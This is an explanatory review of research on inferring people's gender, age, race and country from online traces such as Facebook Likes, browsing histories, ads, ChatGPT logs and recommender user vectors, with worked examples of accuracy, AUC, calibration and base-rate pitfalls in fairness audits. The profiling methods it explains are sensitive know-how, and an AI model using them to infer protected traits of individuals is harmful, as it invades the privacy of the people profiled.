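# Inferring race, gender and age from online behaviour, and how errors in the inference distort fairness audits

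## What is inferred, from what data, and how accuracy is measured

Demographic inference is the estimation of a person's race, gender, age or similar characteristics from other information about them. Online services, advertisers, regulators and academic researchers all make such estimates from the records people leave online. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviewed 327 studies that automatically predicted at least one demographic attribute from online traces. Of these, 241 predicted gender and 157 predicted age, partly because teams in one annual workshop series had to predict both from shared datasets. Only 20 studies dealt with ethnicity or race.

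A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids or limits unequal treatment, and the list varies from one law to another. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) compares two American statutes, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Both protect race, colour, religion, national origin and sex, but only the credit law protects age and marital status, and only the housing law protects disability.

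Inferences about race, gender and age draw on behavioural traces, the records people leave by using a service, such as likes, page visits, searches, ratings, ads seen and chat messages. Unlike public posts, which anyone can see, sequences of clicks are normally visible only to the company that runs the site and whoever it shares data with.

### From liked pages to a predicted gender

The best-known demonstration, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. The researchers wrote each person's Likes as a row of 55,814 entries, one per page, with a 1 if the person had liked the page and a 0 if not. Because the rows were mostly zeros, they compressed them to 100 numbers per user with singular-value decomposition, which finds pages that the same people tend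 to like.

The predictions came from logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 100 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. If a user's sum is 1.6, for example, the estimated probability that the user is a woman is 1/(1 + e^−1.6), or about 0.83. To turn the probability into a single label, a program applies a cut-off, commonly 0.5, which would label this user female.

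To fit the weights, Kosinski and colleagues needed users whose gender was already recorded, and they took it from Facebook profiles. They fitted the model on nine tenths of the users, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had served as the test. The profile entry is the reference label, the value that researchers treat as true when they score a prediction.

Hardly any of the pages need an obvious link to the attribute. A model predicted sexual orientation from the same data, even though fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page. It relied on popular pages that each carried a little information, such as Britney Spears's.

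A proxy is an observable quantity, or an estimate built from it, used in place of a protected attribute that nobody has observed. Chen and colleagues call the observed quantity a proxy variable and the model that turns it into a guess a proxy model. Here the Likes are proxy variables and the 0.83 is the output of a proxy model. Fortune (2026) gives an everyday example from Meta's age checks, in which someone who is offline during school hours is probably of school age.

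The Facebook example includes three situations that people often conflate. First, a page may have mostly female fans, so a recommender that gives weight to that page will treat men and women differently on average, even though nobody has estimated anyone's gender. Second, somebody may deliberately predict gender by choosing it as the target, obtaining labels and fitting a model to them. Third, the compression step that produced the 100 numbers used no gender labels, yet a regression could recover gender from those numbers.

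Those 100 numbers are an early and simple learned user representation, a list of numbers (also called a vector or embedding) that a trained model produces to summarise a user. Large services now build far richer ones. *Learning Universal User Representations Leveraging Cross-domain User Intent at Snapchat* (Ju, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes in up to 5,000 events per user, such as watching videos or interacting with ads and camera filters, and is trained to predict what the user will do next. Snapchat uses the resulting vector in its video recommendations, filters and notifications. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payment company Alipay uses one such vector for recommendation, advertising, audience targeting and risk control.

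Neither company set out to encode gender or age in these vectors, but the vectors may well encode them anyway. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that a recommender can encode such attributes even when its interaction data don't include them, and *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) adds that one vector may encode several at once. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the attribute from the frozen model's vectors. Dou and colleagues evaluate their vectors in the same way, but with commercial targets instead of demographic ones. A successful probe for gender shows that the vector carries information about gender, but not whether the service's own ranking uses that information.

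### Why the attribute is missing, and who wants it

Race, gender and age need to be inferred only when a service does not hold them. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 38 practitioners from 26 organisations. Virtually every company that collected its own data had gender and age. Data on race was scarce outside employment, healthcare and a few financial firms, even though practitioners in every field thought it important. This is partly because European data protection law places race, but not gender or age, in a "special" category with stricter rules. Chen and colleagues point out that under American lending law, credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race, but are not allowed to require applicants to state their race.

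Companies may also lack this data for less formal reasons. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) mentions the habit of collecting as little data as possible and the fear of bad press. Users who are asked may skip the question or answer falsely, according to *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of methods for finding bias in software. Researchers outside the companies have even less access to this data. According to *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias* (2023), they can so rarely obtain users' gender that industry does most of the research on how recommendations differ by gender.

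Practitioners told Andrus and colleagues in interviews that their companies also discouraged inferring demographic data, which seems the obvious way around these obstacles. One worry was that users who exercise a legal right to see their data might be entitled to see what was inferred about them.

People infer these attributes for conflicting purposes. One is commercial profiling. Kosinski and colleagues describe how an American retail chain used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and send them well-timed offers. The offers could have revealed a pregnancy, or wrongly suggested one, to some customers' families.

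Protection has become a second large use of these inferences, especially of age. In January 2026, OpenAI began to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. Google extended its own system to Canada in September. McConvey (2026), in *Google rolls out age inference in Canada*, reports a dispute over the name. Google calls it age estimation, while an international standard links the term "age inference" to verified information. Academic writers mostly use "prediction", "estimation" and "inference" interchangeably.

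The remaining use is to check systems for discrimination. American regulators have used a method called BISG to estimate borrowers' race from surname and address, so that they could test lenders' decisions. Companies do something similar with their own products. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) names Meta and Twitter as examples. It also shows that using a proxy's predictions directly in a fairness measure can make a system look fairer or less fair than it is.

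A classifier built for one of these purposes will work for the others. *Fairness Testing* warns that a model built to infer sensitive attributes for an audit may later be used more broadly. Fabris and colleagues respond with methods that estimate a group's share of a population but label individuals poorly, so they would suit an auditor but be of little help in profiling individuals.

### Measuring accuracy

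Researchers measure accuracy by comparing estimates with reference labels, so an accuracy figure can be no more reliable than the labels. Kosinski and colleagues took gender from users' profiles, but the profiles had no field for ethnicity, so they assigned ethnicity by looking at the profile pictures of 7,000 users. Their result for ethnicity therefore measures agreement with an observer's impression of a photograph. Fabris and colleagues prefer self-reported labels, partly because assigning an identity to someone can itself be harmful. Fixed categories are another problem. Hinds and Joinson found that most gender studies allow only two values, which leaves out people who fit neither.

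Age is an exception to the preference for self-report, because a child who wants an adult account has a reason to lie. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* describes searching for suspected teenagers "even if they list an adult birthday". OpenAI lets adults it has misclassified as minors correct the error with an identity document, which is a record of their age, or a selfie, which only provides another estimate.

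Now suppose the labels are correct and 12% of 10,000 users belong to group A. A classifier correctly identifies 80% of the members (its recall) and 90% of the non-members (its specificity).

| | Labelled A | Not labelled A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In group A | 960 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Not in group A | 880 | 7,920 | 8,800 |
| Total | 1,840 | 8,160 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all users whom the classifier labels correctly, here 960 plus 7,920 out of 10,000, or 88.8%. But of the 1,840 people labelled A (first column), only 960, or 52%, are in the group, so the false discovery rate is 48%. A program that labelled nobody A would still be 88% accurate, even though it would find no one in the group.

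These results depend on the base rate, the group's share of the population. With the same recall and specificity, if A makes up half of the users, accuracy drops to 85%, but 89% of the A labels are correct. If A makes up only 2%, accuracy rises to 89.8%, but only 14% of the A labels are correct. Accuracy can therefore improve while the labels for a small group become mostly wrong, which is a serious problem for an audit of that group.

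Published accuracy figures also need to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the largest group. Hinds and Joinson report that gender predictions often reach 80% accuracy or more. In the data of *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018), 71.7% of users are male, so a program that always guesses "male" is right 71.7% of the time. Age predictions from the same recommender's vectors were 44.9% accurate. The largest of the seven age groups held 34.7% of users, so the classifier had clearly learned something.

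Which error matters most depends on the use. In August 2026 Meta reached a settlement with most American states that limits errors in its age checks. *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that a false positive there means a minor whom the system classifies as an adult. According to the clause reproduced by EFF (2026), a digital rights group, commercially available methods may make that mistake within a year for at most 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of those aged 13 to 15. Their recall, the share of minors they correctly identify, must therefore be at least 90% for the older group and 97% for the younger. Meta's own methods have looser limits of 14% and 7% in the first year, then 10% and 5%. EFF notes that the settlement sets no limit on how often adults may be classified as minors. A system that labelled every user a minor would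 therefore meet all of these limits, and its errors would come to Meta's attention only through the appeals that the settlement requires it to hear.

Sherwood News relays a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT's age prediction classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. If that is a share of minors, recall for minors was around 88%. The figure doesn't show how many accounts labelled under 18 belong to adults, a number that OpenAI's policy of defaulting to the safer experience when unsure probably increases. For Meta's age checks, eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* found no rates for either type of error and no breakdown by demographic group.

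Most classifiers produce a score, which becomes a label only after someone picks a cut-off. A lower cut-off finds more members of the group but also mislabels more non-members. Researchers can compare models without choosing a cut-off by using the AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the classifier in the table gave only its two labels, it would rank a random member above a random non-member 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and tie them 26% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.85.

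That 0.85 would be the same whether A made up 2% or 50% of users. This makes the AUC convenient for comparing studies, but it doesn't show how many labels are right, and it is easy to misread. Kosinski and colleagues write that males and females were "correctly classified in 93% of cases", but their measure is the AUC, so each case is a pair of one man and one woman, and the model did not necessarily label 93% of users correctly.

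A model is calibrated if, among all the users to whom it gives a probability of 0.3, about 30% belong to the group. In the table, a calibrated model with no other information would give 0.52 to each person in the first column and 0.03 to each person in the second. Those probabilities add up to 1,200, the true size of group A, whereas counting the labels gives 1,840. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful for distinguishing users, since a model that gave every user 0.12 would also be calibrated. Calibration also holds only for the population in which it was checked. If A made up 2% of users, the 0.52 should be 0.14.

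Different kinds of research on these inferences answer different questions. Prediction experiments like the one with Likes measure how well a model can recover an attribute from a given kind of trace, among people for whom the researchers hold a reference label. Probes test whether the attribute can be recovered from a vector that a model learned for another task. Neither method shows whether the profile a company holds on someone is correct; to check that, researchers have to show people their profiles or survey them. Given a proxy's errors, statistical theory works out how far, and in which direction, they shift the measured disparity, which is the difference in an outcome such as loan approval between two groups. Audits of advertising systems and recommenders look for such differences in services that people use, and when the auditor has only a proxy for race or gender, its errors affect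 the result. Statutes, settlements and court cases establish what the law lets anyone collect or infer.

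## Experiments that predict age, gender and race from online behaviour

Hinds and Joinson recount that marketers and computer forensics investigators have long guessed who is behind an online account, for example when an investigator suspects that someone is posing as somebody else. Experiments published in 2012 and 2013 tested how accurate such guesses are, using the records of tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose age and gender the researchers already knew. They share a method, which is easiest to follow in the study of Facebook Likes by Kosinski and colleagues.

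### Training a classifier on labelled users

The method starts with a table of users and items like the one described earlier, where an item may be a page, a website or a search topic. In the Likes study, the table had 3.3 billion cells, but only about ten million of them (0.3%) held a 1, each marking a Like. A regression fitted directly to this table would need a separate weight for each of 55,814 pages, and the weight for a page with few fans would mostly reflect chance.

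The next step therefore replaces the pages with a much smaller set of components. A component is a list of weights, one per page, and a user's score on it is the sum of the weights of the pages that user likes. Singular-value decomposition chooses the first component to reproduce as much of the table as possible with one score per user, the second to reproduce as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Two people who like similar pages get similar scores, even if they have few pages in common. Kosinski and colleagues kept 100 components for most attributes, but only 30 for sexual orientation and a few others, because they had fewer labelled users for those.

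Then comes the regression. For gender it is the logistic regression described earlier. For age, which is a number, the researchers used a linear one:

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here C₁ is the user's score on the first component, and the fitting procedure picks the α and β weights that bring the formula closest to the known ages. The last step is to test the model on held-out users, whose labels were not used in the fitting. Testing it on the same users it was fitted to would overstate its accuracy, because a model with many weights also fits chance patterns in their data.

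Pages with no obvious link to gender can still predict it when a user likes many of them. Suppose that 12% of women and 10% of men like a certain page, and that half of all users are women. Knowing that a user likes the page multiplies the odds that the user is a woman by 1.2, which raises the probability from 50% to 54.5%. Ten such pages multiply the odds by 1.2 ten times, giving odds of 6.2 to 1 and a probability of 86%. If a user likes fourteen pages that lean female and six that lean male to the same degree, the six cancel out six of the fourteen, and the remaining eight give a probability of 81%.

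The result also depends on the group's share of users. If the ten cues pointed to a group that makes up 12% of users, the log-odds would start at −1.99 and end at −0.17, which is a probability of 46%. A program with a cut-off of 50% would still place the person outside the group.

This arithmetic assumes that every page adds new information. If all ten pages belong to the same singer, people who like one will tend to like the others, and ten Likes provide little more information than one. The components reduce this double counting, since pages with the same fans load on the same component. Kosinski and colleagues took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and predicted their attributes from random subsets of those Likes. A single Like predicted better than chance, but each additional Like still helped less than the one before. The median user in the full study had 68 Likes.

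### Likes, browsing histories and searches

The model built on Likes reached an AUC of 0.93 for gender and 0.95 for race. The race figure is only for distinguishing African American from Caucasian American users, and leaves out the 13% of labelled users who belonged to neither group. Predicted and actual ages had a correlation of 0.75. Because the users' ages had a standard deviation of 10 years, this leaves a typical error of about 6.6 years, which is large for a sample with an average age under 26.

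A year earlier, *Who Does What on the Web* (Goel, Hofman and Sirer, 2012) studied the browsing histories of 250,000 Americans on a panel run by Nielsen, an audience measurement company. The panel roughly matched the American online population, and people who shared a computer had to log in separately, so the histories did not mix members of a household. The researchers recorded which of the 100,000 most popular web domains each person had visited. Without compressing the data first, they fitted a linear support vector machine. This model also adds up one weight per site, but its weights are chosen to separate the two groups by the widest margin, with a penalty on large weights so that rarely visited sites don't dominate. The researchers used 80% of the panel to fit the model, 10% to choose the strength of the penalty, and the last 10% for testing.

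The model that Goel and colleagues trained on web browsing labelled 76% of people correctly by sex, 80% by age (over or under 25) and 82% by race (White or non-White). Among the sites with the largest weights, a visit to the cosmetics company Lancôme counted as evidence that the user was a woman, and a visit to the sports broadcaster ESPN that the user was a man. Few people visit any one such site, so the model also relied on many popular sites whose audiences lean only slightly towards one group. When Goel and colleagues kept only the half of users about whom the model was most confident, the AUC for sex, race and age rose by about five points, to roughly 0.9. The model must therefore have done worse than its overall figures on the other half, whose browsing was less typical of either group.

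Both of these models were tested on new people from the same source as their training data. Bi, Shokouhi and colleagues (2013) tried a harder task in *Inferring the Demographics of Search Users*, training a model on the Likes of Facebook users and applying it to people searching on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The Facebook data covered 457,000 Americans, and the search data covered 3.3 million users who had signed in during two weeks of October 2012. Microsoft's account records supplied the searchers' age and gender.

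To compare Likes with searches, the researchers converted both into topics. They typed the name of each liked page into Bing and sorted the top ten results into 219 categories from a web directory, such as films or jobs. They did the same with each searcher's queries. This represented every user as a list of 219 shares that added up to one. Matching the wording of Likes and queries directly would have covered only 36% of the searchers.

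The two populations also differed. Women made up 63% of the Facebook sample but 47% of the search sample, and people aged 50 or over made up 2% of one and 24% of the other. Bi and colleagues corrected for this with Bayes' rule:

P(woman | topic) = P(topic | woman) × P(woman) / P(topic)

Bi and colleagues took the first term on the right from Facebook and the overall share of women from Bing. Suppose women are twice as likely as men to be interested in a topic. Interest in it would then raise the probability that a user is a woman from 63% to 77% on Facebook, and from 47% to 64% on Bing. The correction works only if women on Bing have the same interests as women on Facebook, and likewise for men, as Bi and colleagues assumed.

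The AUC for gender fell from 0.836 on held-out Facebook users to 0.803 on searchers, and the AUC for age fell from 0.771 to 0.735. These losses are small for such a large change of setting. However, AUC measures only how well the model ranks users and does not depend on the size of the groups, so the predicted probabilities could still have been wrong. Translating the data into topics may have reduced accuracy more than the move from Facebook to search did. Kosinski and colleagues had reached an AUC of 0.93 for gender with data from the same Facebook app, although their sample and model were different. The accounts did not record religion or political views, so Bi and colleagues could only compare state averages with surveys. The correlations ranged from 0.27 for the share of agnostics to 0.72 for political views, and even a high correlation would not show that the model had labelled individuals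 correctly.

### Why an AUC gets mistaken for a percentage of people

Both papers on Likes report AUC as a percentage, which makes it easy to mistake for the share of people labelled correctly. Kosinski and colleagues give percentages of "cases" for gender and race, but each case is a pair of users. Bi and colleagues describe their AUC figures as the accuracy of classifying age and gender. The definition that would correct this impression appears elsewhere in each paper.

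The difference between AUC and accuracy can be large. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 allows a cut-off that labels about 88% of each group correctly. About 16% of the users in the race test were African American, so at that cut-off some 42% of the users labelled African American would be white. The browsing study reports both measures for sex, with an AUC of about 0.85 and an accuracy of 76%.

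### Predictions from browser settings

Berke, Bacis and colleagues (2024), in *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?*, tested whether a browser's technical settings carry demographic information, as chosen actions such as likes, visits and searches do. In December 2023 they collected browser attributes from 8,400 American participants, who consented to share them and reported their gender, age, race and income. They analysed 13 of the browser attributes, including screen size, language, time zone and graphics hardware.

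Some of the links are easy to understand. Hispanic people made up 11% of the sample, but more than 45% of those whose browser listed American Spanish as a language. Households with an income under $50,000 made up 35% of the sample, but more than 60% of those whose device reported two gigabytes of memory. The researchers trained a separate small neural network for each group on 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The networks' layers only computed weighted sums, so each network was in effect another linear classifier.

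| Group | AUC |
|---|---|
| Men | 0.66 |
| Women | 0.68 |
| Aged 18–34 | 0.64 |
| Aged 35–54 | 0.55 |
| Aged 55 or over | 0.64 |
| White | 0.57 |
| Black | 0.68 |
| Asian | 0.70 |
| Other or mixed race | 0.58 |
| Hispanic | 0.60 |

These scores are far below those for Likes. The middle age group was barely distinguishable from everyone else, and so was the middle income group, at 0.52. Berke and colleagues also trained a classifier for non-Hispanic people, which is the same task with the labels swapped and should give the same AUC. It gave 0.62, so random variation in training can apparently shift a score by 0.02, and small differences between the rows mean little. Still, 13 settings that a person may never have looked at predict race and gender better than chance, and a company that has them usually has much more data about that person.

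### Inference without labelled training data

All of the classifiers described so far needed thousands of people whose gender or race the researchers already knew. Collecting those labels was the expensive part, which limited the work to researchers with a survey panel, a popular app or a company's accounts. A large language model removes this requirement because the text it was trained on already links products, hobbies and turns of phrase to demographic groups. A researcher can give the model a description of someone's activity and a list of possible answers, and ask which is most likely. The researcher then needs labels only to check the answers.

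Using a language model is convenient, but its associations come from other data, and nobody has fitted them to the people whose traits it is predicting. A trained classifier, by contrast, learns its weights from the population under study, or at least from one that the researchers can compare with it.

It also usually returns a label without a score, so researchers can't compute an AUC and report accuracy or F1 instead. F1 combines a group's recall R with its precision P, the share of people given the label who belong to the group (one minus the false discovery rate): F1 = 2PR / (P + R). F1 is low if either is low. A macro F1 averages the groups equally, while a weighted F1 counts each group in proportion to its size, so a model can do badly on a small group and still have a good weighted F1.

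#### Ads on Facebook

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, asked whether the ads that Facebook shows people reveal who they are. Volunteers in an Australian research project donated the ads they saw between 2021 and 2023 and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. After filtering, the dataset contained about 435,000 ad views from 891 people. The researchers used Google's model Gemini 2.0 Flash to describe each ad in words, draw conclusions from each browsing session, and then combine them into one profile per person. Unlike Likes, ads reflect the platform's choices as well as the user's, because the delivery system picks them based on its estimate of who will respond. The model may therefore have been recovering what Facebook's system had already inferred.

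The model predicted the correct gender for 75% of users and the correct age bracket, out of seven, for 41%. Its wrong age predictions were usually close, and the average error across users was 0.85 of a bracket. Shuffling the order of the sessions lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points for both attributes, so most of the information was in which ads people saw.

Chen and colleagues compare these results with "strong" baselines from the Australian census, but the baseline for gender is very weak. It always predicts female, the majority in the census, and scores 36.5% because most of the volunteers were men. Always guessing "male" would have scored 63.5%. For political party, the census baseline scored 3%, whereas always guessing Labor would have scored 37%, close to the model's 40%. For income, the model was right 9% of the time, while always guessing the most common bracket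 would have been right for about 16% of those who gave an income. The result for age is more convincing because no constant guess would have beaten the census baseline of 21% in this sample.

The gender scores also imply that the model misclassified more than a third of the men and very few of the women. Accuracy was 74.88% and macro F1 was 74.87%. With two groups, these figures can be this close only if the model correctly labels about as many men as women, and the sample had 554 men and 318 women.

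Six people also tried the task on 100 sessions. They saw the images of the ads, while the models worked from text descriptions. For gender, the people averaged 74%, GPT-5 scored 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%, but with only 100 sessions each figure is uncertain by eight or nine points, so these differences don't show who was better. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o both scored 60%, less than they would have scored by always guessing the more common gender. For age, the models scored 29% to 36% and the people 22%. The researchers estimated that the automated procedure cost 223 times less than human analysis. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on gender suggests that results from older models understate what the leading models of late 2026 could do.

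#### ChatGPT histories

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They removed every message that a filter flagged as stating the user's own age, gender, family role, religion or background. They then used an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to infer each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

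The language model's weighted F1 was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Zaman and Garimella also trained a conventional classifier on word counts, writing style and topics from the same histories, and it scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48. Although the language model had seen no labelled users, it was much better at country, somewhat better at gender and barely better at age. Its country score is partly due to language, since the filter left Portuguese messages in Portuguese.

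The averages hide large differences between groups.

| Attribute | Group | People | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women | 360 | 0.50 |
| | Men | 697 | 0.89 |
| Age | 18–24 | 389 | 0.69 |
| | 25–34 | 424 | 0.51 |
| | 35–44 | 185 | 0.35 |
| | 45 or over | 59 | 0.00 |
| Country | India | 456 | 0.95 |
| | Brazil | 205 | 0.81 |
| | Nigeria | 206 | 0.75 |
| | Pakistan | 190 | 0.53 |

The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It did not identify anyone aged 45 or over.

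To find out why, Zaman and Garimella had the model explain each answer in two or three sentences and sorted 600 of these explanations by theme. Four stereotypes recurred. The model treated technical subjects, such as programming or finance, as a sign of a man. It treated technical skill as a sign of someone in a Western country, and fluent English without local words as a sign of an American. It also treated interest in current software or trends as a sign of youth, even in users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling programs. A model's explanation doesn't always give the real cause of its answer, so the explanations alone would be weak evidence, but they fit the pattern of errors in the table well.

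The paper's own counts contradict its claim that the model mistook about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis for Americans or British people. Those shares include all of the model's errors for the two groups, about 140 people, but the model labelled only 113 people in the whole sample "United States" or "United Kingdom". The precision for India implies that the model also placed about 60 people in India who lived elsewhere.

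The model could make some inferences from little text. It was right about gender for 73% of users with the first 5% of their history, compared with 76% with the full history. Even without any text, answering "male" every time would have been right for 66% of them. More text sometimes reduced accuracy. The model placed 94% of Brazilians correctly with a quarter of their history, but only 81% with all of it.

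For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. ChatGPT histories gave the highest weighted F1 for age (0.54), Google searches for gender (0.90) and YouTube searches for religion (0.83). For gender, ChatGPT histories scored 0.88 in this group, compared with 0.76 in the full sample, largely because 174 of the 212 people were men, which left fewer women to misclassify. Recall for women from ChatGPT histories was 0.53, hardly more than in the full sample. The model did not correctly identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of the four sources. This suggests a problem with the model, since it is unlikely that all four kinds of record lack signs of middle age.

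#### Profiles on X

In the third experiment, *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models with web access only the name of an account on X, formerly Twitter, and the models had to find the data themselves. The reference labels came from 1,384 people who had shared their account names and answered a survey in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 both inferred gender, age and social class correctly more than half of the time, but only GPT-4o did so for political orientation.

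Alizadeh and colleagues call this well above chance, since every attribute except gender had three or four classes. But one of the four age classes ran from 25 to 64. The median age in the original survey was 33, so a program that put everybody in that class would probably have been right about most of them. The classes for social class and politics have the same weakness, because the researchers merged the three middle answers of a five-point scale into one. GPT-4o was about equally good at recognising men and women, whereas o3 was clearly better at recognising men than women. GPT-4o was worst at identifying the politics of conservatives.

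The team also created 48 fictitious accounts to see which parts of a profile the models used. X suspended 21 of them, which left too few for firm conclusions. However, the models still answered questions about the suspended accounts, which showed only a name and a picture, and their accuracy on gender and politics hardly changed. If the same is true of real accounts, much of the gender result comes from names and photographs rather than online behaviour. GPT-4o had written the fictitious accounts' posts to fit assigned demographic profiles, so a GPT model that identified the intended gender or politics may have relied on the same stereotypes used to write the posts. Llama-3-8B-Web, a smaller open model, did not label any of the accounts female.

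### Baselines, categories and samples

A held-out test gives a fair estimate of a model's accuracy for people like those in the sample, sorted into the categories the researchers chose. For studies that report both accuracy and group sizes, the table compares the model's accuracy with that of always guessing the largest group.

| Prediction | Number of classes | Always guessing the largest group | Model |
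|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, sex from browsing | 2 | 57% | 76% |
| Goel and colleagues, age from browsing | 2 | 76% | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues, gender from ads | 2 | 64% | 75% |
| Chen and colleagues, age from ads | 7 | 21% | 41% |
| Zaman and Garimella, gender from chats | 2 | 66% | 76% |
| Zaman and Garimella, age from chats | 4 | 40% | 52% |
| Zaman and Garimella, country from chats | any country | 43% | 81% |

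The highest accuracy for age, 80%, is only four percentage points above guessing, while the lowest, 41%, is twice the accuracy of guessing. For gender, the 2012 classifier improved on guessing by more than either language model did. The data and the people studied differ too much to compare the methods directly, but the table provides no evidence that language models made these predictions more accurate, though they did change who can make them.

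Coarse categories make predictions easier but less useful. The browsing study's 82% for race comes from a division into White and non-White, which puts Black, Hispanic and Asian people into one class. It doesn't show how many Black users the model would recognise, and an audit of how a service treats Black users would need that figure. None of the three experiments with language models tested race. Zaman and Garimella had data on caste for their Indian participants but left it out because they feared that testing such predictions would help to legitimise them.

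The samples consist of people who agreed to take part, and some groups agree more readily than others. Berke and colleagues asked 12,461 people to share their browser data, and 67% did. Women were slightly less likely to share than men, people over 65 were less likely than those aged 35 to 44, and people who worried about tracking were much less likely than those who didn't. People aged 65 or over made up 4% of those who shared, compared with 23% of American adults. Nobody can test a classifier on the people who refused, and some of them may have set up their browsers differently because they dislike tracking. The Australian volunteers were also unusual. About three quarters had a university degree, and 3% supported the Liberal–National coalition, one of the country's two main political blocs. Zaman and Garimella describe their participants as younger, more technical and more fluent in English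 than their compatriots, and think this may have made the participants easier to profile.

Only Bi and colleagues trained a model on one population and checked it against individual labels in another, and their result was encouraging for ranking users. The evidence on language models' errors is less encouraging. Gemini misclassified mostly men when it inferred gender from Australians' ads, while Llama misclassified mostly women when it inferred gender from chats. The models, data and countries all differed, so we can't tell which difference reversed the bias. An auditor who used one study's error rates to correct the other's labels would push the estimate in the wrong direction.

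## Tests for protected attributes inside learned user representations

A recommender condenses each user's likes, ratings or clicks into a vector and uses the vector to rank items. If the vector encodes the user's gender or age, anyone who obtains it can infer these attributes without seeing the original records, and the ranking may depend on them.

### How a recommender learns a user vector

Matrix factorisation starts from the table of users and items described earlier. It gives every user a short list of numbers p and every item a list q of the same length. To predict the user's interest in an item, it multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products:

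score = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

A user with the vector (1.2, −0.3) and a film with the vector (0.8, 0.5) get a score of 1.2 × 0.8 + (−0.3) × 0.5 = 0.81. The numbers in the vectors start out random. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* uses a variant called Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which repeatedly picks a film that a user has watched and one that the user hasn't, and shifts the vectors slightly so that the watched film scores higher.

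The numbers in each vector have no preassigned meaning. Training gives films with the same audience similar vectors and moves the vectors of the people in that audience towards them. If most of those people are women, women's vectors will on average differ from men's, even though gender was never an input.

A variational autoencoder uses a neural network to compute each user's vector. The encoder takes a user's row of ones and zeros and outputs a mean and a spread for each entry of the vector. The program draws the vector, called z, from the corresponding bell curves, and the decoder turns z into a score for every item. Training reduces the errors in reconstructing the user's row, and a penalty keeps the bell curves close to one with mean 0 and spread 1. Matrix factorisation stores a vector for each user in its training data, whereas the encoder can compute one for any new user with a history.

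### A proof that useful vectors leak, and its limits

The 2018 paper on adversarial training also offers a proof that a good recommender must leak. Let v be whether a user likes an item, v̂ the recommender's prediction and d the user's gender. H(v|d) is the uncertainty about v that remains once we know the gender, and I(v; v̂) is the information that the prediction gives about v. The theorem states:

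if I(v; v̂) > H(v|d), then I(v̂; d) > 0

Under the condition on the left, the information gender gives about v and the information the predictions give about v add up to more than the total uncertainty about v. The two must therefore overlap, so the predictions must carry some information about gender. Since the program computes the predictions from the user vector, the vector must carry at least as much.

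The theorem requires far more accurate predictions than the paper implies when it concludes that "any meaningful recommendation system" leaks. If 60% of women and 40% of men like a film, and there are equal numbers of both, the uncertainty about whether a user likes it is 1 bit. Knowing the user's gender lowers that only to 0.97 bits. The theorem applies only if the predictions supply more than 0.97 bits, which means being right about 99.7% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, the best recommender put the last film a user watched among its ten suggestions for 3% of users. Real recommenders don't come near the threshold, so the theorem can't establish whether they leak.

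### The probe test

To test whether a recommender's user vectors encode a protected attribute, researchers train a probe on the frozen vectors of some users and score it on others. Most report balanced accuracy, the average of each group's recall. In MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings that most of these studies use, 4,331 of the 6,040 users are men. A probe that always predicts "male" has an accuracy of 71.7% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, because its recall is 100% for men and 0% for women. With three age groups, a probe that always predicts the same group has a balanced accuracy of 33%.

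*RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces attribute inference attacks to earlier work that used logistic regression to predict gender directly from film ratings, an approach best known from the 2012 paper *BlurMe*. A probe tests whether gender can also be predicted from the much shorter vector that a model learns to represent each user.

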